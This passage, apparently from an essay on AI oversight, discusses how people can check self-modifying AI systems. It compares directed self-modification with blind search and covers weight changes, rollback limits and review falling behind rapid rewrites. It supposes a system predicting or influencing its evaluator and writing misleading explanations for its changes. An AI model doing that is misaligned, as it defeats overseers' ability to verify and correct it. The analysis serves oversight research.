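Directed self-modification is easier to check than blind search as long as people control the evaluator and keep the system from predicting it too well, because they can then compare the stated reason for each change with evidence the system didn't supply. If the system can anticipate or influence that evidence, its explanations are much less reliable, and blind search has the advantage that no part of it plans how to pass the evaluation. An evolutionary search that uses language models to propose changes falls in between, because the models can write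 misleading explanations even though the search around them has no plan.

A system's changes to itself are also much harder to understand when it changes its foundation model instead of its scaffold. People can read the new training code and the argument for it, but they can't read the billions of weights that result. They have to judge the new model mainly by its behaviour in tests, much as they would a product of blind search.

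On either route, restoring an old version doesn't undo what the newer one has already done, such as merging code into other projects or producing training data for the next model. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more of the newer version's work people have to trace.

The speed of self-modification could remove the directed route's remaining advantage. If an agent rewrites itself every 12 hours and a careful review takes a week, 14 more versions will appear before reviewers finish checking the first. They can make the agent wait, which slows its improvement, or let it continue and review a version that is no longer running.
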